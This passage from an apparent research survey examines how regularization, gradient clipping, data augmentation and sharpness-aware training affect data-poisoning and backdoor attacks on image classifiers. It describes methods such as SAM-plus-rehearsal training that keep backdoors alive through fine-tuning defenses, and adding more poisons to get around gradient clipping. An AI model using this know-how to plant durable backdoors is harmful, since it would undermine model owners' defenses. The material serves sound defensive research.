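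Retuning the penalty also depends on the attack raising the error on the trusted data. An availability attack raises the error on ordinary pictures, so the owner can see which penalty works best. If the attack is targeted and the owner's five hundred trusted pictures don't include the target, the owner has no reason to change the penalty, even if a different one would have stopped the attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work.

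### Penalties on unusual weights

An owner can also penalize only outlier weights, those far from the normal range. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) tests such a penalty on models trained on availability poisons, often called unlearnable examples. A threshold sets how far from the normal range a weight must be before it is penalized. If the threshold is too low, the penalty also constrains normal weights and accuracy suffers, and if it is too high, outliers remain.

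The penalty works less well when the poisoner may change each pixel by 8 steps, because large changes make it easy for the network to link the added pattern to the label without any abnormal weights. If the pixel changes have no limit, the poisoned pictures amount to a different dataset and the trained model has no outliers. A defense that relies on abnormal weights is therefore weakest where the shortcut is easiest to learn. SAM's failure on error-minimizing poisons is similar.

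### The missing weight-decay experiment

He and colleagues didn't vary weight decay when they compared ways of training the victim. Nobody seems to have published a sweep over weight-decay strengths for gradient matching, Sleeper Agent or the sharpness-aware versions of either. The closest result is from Huang and colleagues, who found that MetaPoison images kept most of their effect when the victim's regularization changed. More often, researchers hold weight decay constant. For instance, Granziol and Flynn report poisoning results at learning rates of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, all with a weight decay of 0.0005.

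Granziol varied the strength of regularization for a backdoor with a fixed, L-shaped trigger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Stronger regularization lowered the attack's success rate, but it always lowered test accuracy too. When it was combined with data augmentation, the attacker had to poison a much larger share of the data. An attacker can add this trigger without a surrogate model, so the experiment doesn't test whether poisons tuned to one model's gradients still work on a model trained with a different penalty.

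*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) models how honest participants' settings, including weight decay, affect a backdoor in *federated learning*, where many participants train a shared model and each sends in updates. In its simulations, more training steps by honest participants reduced the attack's success. Unlike a data poisoner, the attacker controls a participant's training.

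A study of a different attack shows how such a sweep could mislead if it is too coarse. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), attackers altered test pictures on a surrogate and then showed them to the finished model. The study trained a model with 18 weight-decay values:

| Weight decay | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88% | 16% |
| 0.000004 | 87% | 41% |
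| 0.00002 | 89% | 17% |
| 0.0005 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 93% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 11% |

The weight decay values with the best clean accuracy gave no protection, and the strongest decay gave a little. Comparing only 0.0005 with 0.01 would suggest that weight decay helps, while comparing only 0.000004 with 0.0005 would suggest that it hurts. Poisoning may respond differently to weight decay, but the test should cover a similarly wide range.

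To fill the gap, a researcher could craft ordinary and sharpness-aware poisons on one ResNet-18 with a weight decay of 0.0005, then train victim models on them at ten or more weight decay strengths from zero to 0.01. The targets and wrong labels should be the same at every strength. If the targets differed between strengths, it could take about 200 per strength to bring the standard error of a difference in success rate down to five percentage points. The researcher would record attack success, clean accuracy, the weight norm and the spherical sharpness of $L$, and repeat the test on an architecture without normalization.

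A second set of victim models should be trained with learning rates adjusted to keep $\eta/\|\theta\|^2$ constant. In a normalized network, this ratio determines how far a step turns the weight vector, so halving the weights has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. Without this control, a drop in attack success could come from faster training rather than a flatter solution. If attack success fell only where clean accuracy also fell, as in Granziol's experiments, the model's owner would gain little from the extra decay.

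### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Weight decay acts on the weights, but an owner can also limit what any single training example does to them. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested this with DP-SGD, an algorithm designed to stop models from leaking private training data. For each picture in a batch of size $B$, the owner computes the gradient $g_i$, shortens it to at most a length $C$, adds up the results and adds Gaussian noise:

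$$\frac1B\left(\sum_i g_i\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\sigma C\,z\right),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Hong and colleagues clipped gradients and added noise because poisons in their tests produced longer gradients than clean examples, pointing in different directions. In one targeted attack on a model already trained on clean data, the poison's gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as a clean example's. With clipping and noise, the ratio fell to 1.14 and the attack failed.

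Their targeted attacker has full knowledge of the model and inserts a single correctly labelled poison while the owner continues training. For each of 100 targets, the attacker may try many candidate poisons and needs only one to succeed. The last column below shows the share of clean accuracy lost to the defense. Purchase-100 is a set of shopping records, and $\sigma=0$ means clipping alone.

| Data and model | Clipping length $C$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
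|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | none | none | 46.58% | none |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 4.0 | 0.01 | 8.97% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, small image network | none | none | 50.00% | none |
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 0.1 | 0 | 21.00% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 0.1 | 0.4 | 21.21% | 15% |

The defense more than halves the attack's success in both cases, but it greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding noise made the accuracy loss smaller, which is odd because noise usually lowers accuracy. A model trained on clean data with clipping and noise also stayed harder to poison later. When the owner continued its training in the ordinary way, the Purchase-100 attack succeeded 16.67% of the time.

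Attackers can get around clipping by adding more poisons. When Hong and colleagues allowed several poisons per target on Purchase-100, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping length. Tighter clipping only raised the average number of poisons needed, from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding noise of 0.4 cut the success rate to 7.14%, and the attacks that still worked needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

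Using many poisons helps an attacker overcome the noise. Purchase-100 has 10,000 training records, and the owner trains for 50 more epochs in batches of 100, which is 5,000 steps. Each poison takes part in 50 of those steps and can push the weights by at most $50C$ in total. The noise is random, so its total along any one direction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5000}\,\sigma C$, or about $28C$ at $\sigma=0.4$. One poison can push at most about twice that far, while 27 poisons can push up to $1{,}350C$. The real push is smaller, because a poison's gradient shrinks as the model learns it. A typical gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10 uses 500 poisons.

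Clipping also keeps each gradient's direction, which is what a gradient-matching attacker optimizes. Noise changes the direction at each step but averages out over many steps. So this defense probably wouldn't work as well against poisons crafted by gradient matching as it did against single poisons, but Hong and colleagues didn't test gradient-matching poisons.

The defense had mixed results against availability attacks on a linear model that separates coats from dresses. When the attacker added randomly mislabelled examples equal to 40% of the clean data, the share of accuracy lost fell from 2.8% without clipping to 1.1% with a clipping length of 4. Against a stronger attack, clipping to a length of 2 raised the share lost from 17.8% to 21.7%. That attack used 3,970 copies of a single coat and 350 copies of two dresses. Hong and colleagues call it unrealistic because anyone who looked at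 the dataset would see the copies.

### Mix-Up and Cut-Out

Two of the victims in the sharpness-aware poisoning experiments used stronger data augmentation. With Mix-Up, the owner trains on blends of two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion $m$:

$$\tilde x=m\,x_i+(1-m)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde y=m\,y_i+(1-m)\,y_j.$$

With Cut-Out, the owner covers a random square of each picture and leaves its label unchanged. He et al. tested both on ResNet-18 victims with CIFAR-10. In each cell, the first number is the result for the ordinary attack and the second is for the version with the sharpness step.

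| Victim's training | Gradient matching, success | Sleeper Agent, success | Error-minimizing, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 73.1% / 80.1% | 91.8% / 97.1% | 21.2% / 10.9% |
| Cut-Out | 82.4% / 90.3% | 97.8% / 100.0% | 22.6% / 11.2% |
| Mix-Up | 58.4% / 65.5% | 69.7% / 76.5% | 40.8% / 36.7% |

Mix-Up weakened every attack, including the sharpness-aware ones, and weakened Sleeper Agent more than SAM did. It cut Sleeper Agent's success by 22 points and gradient matching's by 15. Judging by the standard errors in the main experiments, the first reduction is far too large to be chance, and the second is about three standard errors. But these attacks still succeed more than half the time, and a model with 40.8% clean accuracy is of little use when training on clean data would give 94.8%.

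The sharpness step kept its lead of about seven points in targeted and backdoor attacks on Mix-Up victims, but its lead for error-minimizing poisons shrank from 10.3 points to 4.1. The step accounts for small changes in the weights, which may help little when the owner changes the images themselves.

Cut-Out strengthened both the targeted and the backdoor attacks, by 9.3 and 6.0 points without the sharpness step. Each gain is only about two standard errors, so it is safer to conclude only that Cut-Out doesn't protect the owner.

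Mix-Up and Cut-Out replace the dataset before the owner computes any loss, so training minimizes a different $L$, whereas SAM and weight decay keep the poisoned dataset and change which solution training reaches. Neither Mix-Up nor Cut-Out is designed to find a flat minimum. The trained model may still end up in a flatter one, but He and colleagues didn't measure that. They suggest that Mix-Up works because it changes the training data so drastically.

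Mix-Up weakens a poison partly by shrinking its pixel changes. Blending two pictures equally reduces a change of 16 steps per pixel to 8 and lays a second picture over it. Under ordinary training, lowering the attacker's limit from 16 steps to 8 cut gradient matching's success on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 35.4%, and Sleeper Agent's from 90.9% to 31.5%. Many blends are less even, which may be why Mix-Up reduces success less than halving the limit does. The blended label also differs from the one the attacker used to match the gradients. Cut-Out leaves the rest of the picture at full strength with its original label, so the gradient from the uncovered part can still push the weights in the attacker's direction.

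Geiping and colleagues applied cropping and flipping to their poisons while crafting them. An attacker who expected Mix-Up could similarly blend the poisons with other images during crafting, but He and colleagues didn't try this.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also acts on the pictures, although its formula resembles SAM's. At each step the owner finds small pixel changes that raise the loss the most, then trains on the changed pictures:

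$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big).$$

Adversarial training is a natural defense against availability poisons because it trains the model on the nearby pictures with the highest loss, whereas SAM perturbs the weights. If the owner's pixel limit is as large as the attacker's, the owner can erase or reverse the added pattern during training, and the model has to learn from the rest of the picture.

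He and colleagues tested it only on availability attacks. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Poisons in the training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 21.2% | 82.0% |
| Error-minimizing with the sharpness step | 10.9% | 73.2% |
| Error-maximizing | 11.9% | 80.3% |
| Error-maximizing with the sharpness step | 9.6% | 72.5% |

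Adversarial training restored most of the accuracy in every case, far more than SAM or Mix-Up did. Even without poisons, it typically lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy from about 95% to 85%. The ordinary error-minimizing poisons lowered accuracy only about 3 points below that 85%, and the sharpness-aware ones about 12. Those two losses are rough because the 85% comes from other studies with their own training settings, but the 9-point gap between the poisons was measured in a single experiment and doesn't depend on that baseline. The sharpness step therefore still helped the attacker even though the owner was defending against changes in the pixels.

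## Flatness when a poisoned model is fine-tuned

Many model owners download a finished classifier, or pay someone to train one, and then train it briefly on their own pictures instead of starting from random weights. This fine-tuning adapts the model to a new task, and it can also remove a backdoor. If an attacker has poisoned the finished model, the backdoor only has to survive a short move away from weights that the attacker may know exactly. The poison doesn't have to work on a network trained from a different random start.

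### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Let $\theta_B$ be the backdoored weights and $\theta_F$ the weights after fine-tuning. If the two are at most $\rho$ apart, the definition of sharpness gives

$$Q(\theta_F)\le Q(\theta_B)+S_Q(\theta_B),$$

with no assumption about seeds. Independently trained networks lie too far apart for this bound to help, but fine-tuning covers much less ground, and Wang and colleagues recovered most of a poisoned model's clean accuracy within a distance of 1.

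Suppose $Q$ is zero at $\theta_B$ and has upward curvature $h$ in the direction of fine-tuning, so that $Q=\tfrac12hd^2$ at distance $d$ from $\theta_B$. With cross-entropy loss, the model assigns probability $e^{-Q}$ to the attacker's label on a typical triggered image.

| Distance moved | Flat backdoor, $h=1$ | Sharp backdoor, $h=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 8% |
| 2 | 14% | 0% |

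Flatness matters when fine-tuning moves the weights an intermediate distance, because both backdoors survive a very short move and neither survives a long one. The distance depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the gradient of the loss on the owner's clean pictures. If the model already fits those pictures almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and the weights barely move. An attacker can therefore protect a backdoor either by flattening $Q$ or by making the model fit clean pictures so well that fine-tuning barely changes it.

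### A backdoor that survives fine-tuning

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. Their attacker is much stronger than a data poisoner, because the attacker chooses the trigger, poisons the data, runs the whole first training and hands over the finished model. The victim then fine-tunes it on a small set of clean images.

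The attacker trains in two steps:

1. Train for 150 epochs with SAM on a mixture of clean and triggered pictures, with a radius of 0.05.
2. Continue for 100 epochs on clean pictures only, at a tenth of the learning rate, with a penalty for moving away from the weights $\theta_0$ that the first step reached.

In the second step, the attacker simulates the owner's later fine-tuning and adds a penalty from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn a new task without forgetting an old one. One version of the penalty, elastic weight consolidation, adds $\sum_jF_j(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2$ to the loss, where $F_j$ estimates how strongly the first step's loss responds to weight $j$.

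SAM flattens $L$ here, but $L$ includes the backdoor. If a share $p$ of the mixture is triggered, then

$$L=(1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}}+p\,Q\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q\le\frac{L}{p},$$

because no loss is negative. With $p=0.1$, wherever $L$ stays below 0.02, $Q$ stays below 0.2. A region where $L$ is low and flat is therefore one where the backdoor works. With 1% poison the same $L$ only guarantees that $Q$ is below 2, which is much weaker. For Sleeper Agent and gradient matching there is no such bound, since the triggered or target picture is not in the training data.

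Pham and colleagues argue that fine-tuning raises the loss on the mixture by at most $\tfrac12\lambda\|\theta_F-\theta_B\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest curvature, and that SAM makes $\lambda$ nearly zero. They didn't measure $\lambda$. Their argument also leaves out the gradient of the mixture loss at $\theta_B$, which needn't be zero after a step on clean images alone. Their more direct evidence is the loss on triggered test images along a straight line from $\theta_B$ to $\theta_F$, which stays low throughout for their backdoor but rises for an ordinary one while the clean loss stays level.

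The next table shows how often a BadNets backdoor still worked after four kinds of fine-tuning. The models were ResNet-18s, the attacker poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, and the owner had 2,500 clean images. NAD is a defense in which a fine-tuned copy of the model guides the fine-tuning of the original.

| Attacker's training | SGD, rate 0.005 | SGD, rate 0.01 | NAD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
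| Ordinary, but with SAM | 28.6% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| Two steps, without SAM | 96.3% | 40.5% | 80.0% | 6.1% |
| Two steps, with SAM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SAM alone gave almost no protection against SGD at the higher learning rate or against NAD. Rehearsal on clean pictures gave much more protection, and adding SAM increased it further. Against an owner who fine-tuned with SAM, rehearsal gave almost no protection, and the protection came from the attacker's own use of SAM. These results cover one attack on one dataset and have no error bars, but differences of 60 or 90 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

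In the second row, SGD removed a backdoor that SAM left untouched at the same learning rate, which is strange if one considers only flatness. This is possibly because training with SAM stops where the gradient at the perturbed weights is about zero. The ordinary gradient needn't be zero there, so SGD can still move the model out of the region. Clean accuracy is consistent with this explanation, since it fell from 90.2% to 87.6% under SGD at the lower rate but was 90.5% under SAM. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation.

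That row also matters for attackers who control only the data. An owner who trains with SAM on a dataset containing BadNets images unknowingly performs the attacker's first step. The backdoor may then survive later fine-tuning with SAM, though probably not ordinary fine-tuning.

The second step needs both a low learning rate and the penalty. When Pham and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.01 and dropped the penalty, the attacker's own simulated fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate to 7%. Keeping the penalty at that learning rate held the success rate at 82%, but clean accuracy fell to 85%. With the full method and 1% of the images poisoned, at least 99.8% of triggered images still fooled the model after each of three defenses.

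Results were less clear on ImageNet-10, a set of about 10,000 larger photographs. After SAM fine-tuning, the resilient BadNets backdoor worked 86% of the time. A resilient version of the Blended backdoor, whose trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image, worked 47% of the time. The owner had only about 500 clean pictures, and the defense itself lowered the ordinary BadNets model's clean accuracy from 90% to 37%.

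### Fine-tuning with SAM on clean pictures

The SAM column in that table stands for FT-SAM, a defense from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. The researchers first examined why ordinary fine-tuning fails. They fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The gradients were tiny because the network already fitted clean images well. The neurons that responded most to the trigger had no larger gradients than the rest, though they tended to have larger weights.

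FT-SAM exploits this. It takes an uphill step on the clean pictures, but scales the step by the size of each weight. If $g_j$ is the gradient for weight $j$, that weight moves by

$$\hat v_j=\rho\,\frac{\theta_j^2\,g_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k\theta_k^2g_k^2}}.$$

A weight ten times as large as another with the same gradient moves a hundred times as far. This scaling changes what $\rho$ measures, so the $\rho=2$ that the researchers used on CIFAR-10 isn't comparable with a plain radius of 0.05.

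The uphill step also moves the model by making the gradient larger. For example, a single weight with clean loss $10\theta^2$ has an ordinary gradient of 0.02 at $\theta=0.001$. After an uphill step of 0.05, the gradient is 1.02, about fifty times as large. A single weight would only bounce back and forth across the bottom of the valley, but with millions of weights the bouncing can push the model away from where it started. The loss includes no triggered pictures, so it doesn't hold the backdoor in place. In the experiments, the neurons with the largest weights shrank the most.

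The table shows backdoor success on CIFAR-10 for five of ten attacks and the averages over all ten, with 10% of the data poisoned in each attack. The low-frequency attack uses a smooth pattern as its trigger, SSBA gives each picture its own faint trigger, and WaNet warps the picture slightly.

| Attack | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| WaNet | 98.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
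| Blended | 97.7% | 82.2% | 4.9% |
| SSBA | 97.1% | 90.0% | 2.8% |
| Low-frequency | 99.1% | 93.9% | 3.8% |
| Average success, ten attacks | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% |

FT-SAM makes a very large difference, but only where ordinary fine-tuning doesn't already work. The rise in clean accuracy is a little misleading because it comes from two attacks that had left their models at about 84.5%. Over the other eight attacks, FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy by half a point on average. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM reduced average backdoor success from 89.6% to 1.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 41.8%. The drop in clean accuracy was larger there, from 56.4% to 52.2%, compared with 55.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

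Other groups found that FT-SAM had a smaller advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on 1% of the training data cut a Blended backdoor's success rate to 4.8%, and FT-SAM cut it to 2.1%. In the FT-SAM experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data left the success rate at 88.0%. It is hard to tell which result for ordinary fine-tuning is more reliable. Three of the seven success rates the Fisher paper gives for ordinary fine-tuning match its figures for a pruning defense on the same attacks to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

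Pham and colleagues found that the fine-tuning settings matter a great deal. An ordinary Blended backdoor still succeeded 58.3% of the time after fine-tuning with SGD at a learning rate of 0.005, 8.5% with SGD at 0.01, and 33.1% with SAM. They ran SAM with a learning rate of 0.005 and a radius of 0.05, whereas the original defense used 0.01 and 2. The FT-SAM researchers warn that a small radius may not fully remove a backdoor. The perfect survival of the two-step backdoor is therefore evidence that it withstands a milder defense, but possibly not that it withstands FT-SAM at full strength.

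### Do backdoored models sit in sharper minima?

FT-SAM's success fits the idea that a backdoored model sits in a sharp minimum and that moving it to a flat one removes the backdoor. The Fisher paper makes this claim and reports that, across models with four different backdoors, the largest curvature fell from 564–716 to 1.2–2.8 after its defense.

But the paper measures the curvature of a different loss from the one the model was trained on. According to its appendix, the researchers computed the loss on clean pictures and on triggered pictures with their *true* labels. A backdoored model is designed to get those triggered pictures wrong, so it isn't at a minimum of this loss.

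The choice of label can produce the sharpness by itself. Let $f_k$ be the network's score for class $k$, $p_k$ the probability it gives that class, and $y_k$ equal to 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise. For one picture, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights is

$$J^\top BJ+\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,\nabla^2f_k,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the scores and $B=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. On a triggered picture, a backdoored model is almost certain of the attacker's class $a$, so $B$ is nearly zero. Under the attacker's label, every $p_k-y_k$ is nearly zero too, and the loss is flat. Under the true label $t$, what remains is $\nabla^2f_a-\nabla^2f_t$, which can be large. The same weights and the same picture can therefore give a flat loss or a sharp one. This may be part of why *BackdoorBench* found poisoned pictures flat while the Fisher paper found backdoored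 models sharp.

The paper's theorem has a related weakness because its proof assumes that a small change to a few trigger-related weights makes the model lose its response to the trigger. This is the same as assuming that $Q$ is sharp, and Pham and colleagues built backdoors for which the assumption is false.

FIP, the defense in the Fisher paper, fine-tunes on 1% of the training data with a penalty on a proxy for curvature and a second penalty that protects weights important for clean images. Across eight attacks, it cut backdoor success from about 100% to between 0.1% and 2.6%. Without the curvature penalty, success still fell to between 2.7% and 6.4%, so the penalty helped, but most of the reduction came from the rest of the procedure.

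Granziol and Flynn dispute that curvature in the weights is a general sign of poisoning. When they poisoned logistic regression on handwritten digits, the largest curvature in the weights rose only marginally, while curvature in the pixels rose substantially. The small rise in weight curvature is easy to explain in linear regression, where the matrix of second derivatives is $X^\top X$, with $X$ holding the inputs, and so doesn't depend on the labels. If an attacker alters 1% of the inputs, each by a tenth of a typical input's length, the class averages that produce the largest curvatures move by only about 0.1%. They also cite an attack on neural networks in which the attacker edited the weights by hand and kept the largest curvatures up to 100 times smaller.

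Their other objection is that retraining can move the weights a long way, so curvature measured at one point may be uninformative about the point where the model ends up. This objection is good when the victim trains from scratch but weaker for fine-tuning, which moves the weights less. Even then, the curvature has to be measured on the right loss.

### Which loss, and on which pictures

SAM helps the defender in FT-SAM and the attacker in the two-step backdoor because they apply it to different data.

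| Who trains | Pictures and labels in the loss | Effect on $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, first step | Clean, plus triggered with the attacker's label | SAM lowers and flattens $Q$ along with the rest |
| Attacker, second step | Clean only, with a penalty on moving | The penalty keeps the weights where $Q$ is low |
| Owner using FT-SAM or FIP | Clean only | The weights move and $Q$ is free to rise |

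Flattening the clean loss doesn't require a change in $Q$, though. If the clean loss is already flat around $\theta_B$ and its gradient is small, SAM fine-tuning changes the model little, and the backdoor stays. This is probably what happened in the two-step attack. Pham and colleagues recorded much smaller gradients early in fine-tuning than for ordinary backdoors, although they used SGD rather than SAM.

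The Fisher paper also tested an attacker who flattens the loss without rehearsing. The attacker trained a BadNets model with the curvature penalty at increasing strengths, and the owner then applied FIP.

| Strength of the attacker's penalty | Success before the defense | Success after | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 87.7% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
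| 0.5 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 9.1% |

A flatter loss made the backdoor harder to plant and somewhat harder to remove. The surviving share rose almost fivefold, but the final backdoor still worked only 7% of the time. That is close to what SAM alone achieved against SGD at the higher learning rate in the other study, and far below the 100% reached with the rehearsal step.

The three groups used triggers that appear in the training pictures, and none fine-tuned a model poisoned by gradient matching or Sleeper Agent. A targeted poison might be harder to remove than a backdoor, since a change to a single picture's classification barely affects the owner's clean loss. It might instead be easier to remove if the misclassified picture is close to a class boundary. Testing this would take only a few epochs of fine-tuning on models that other researchers have already poisoned.
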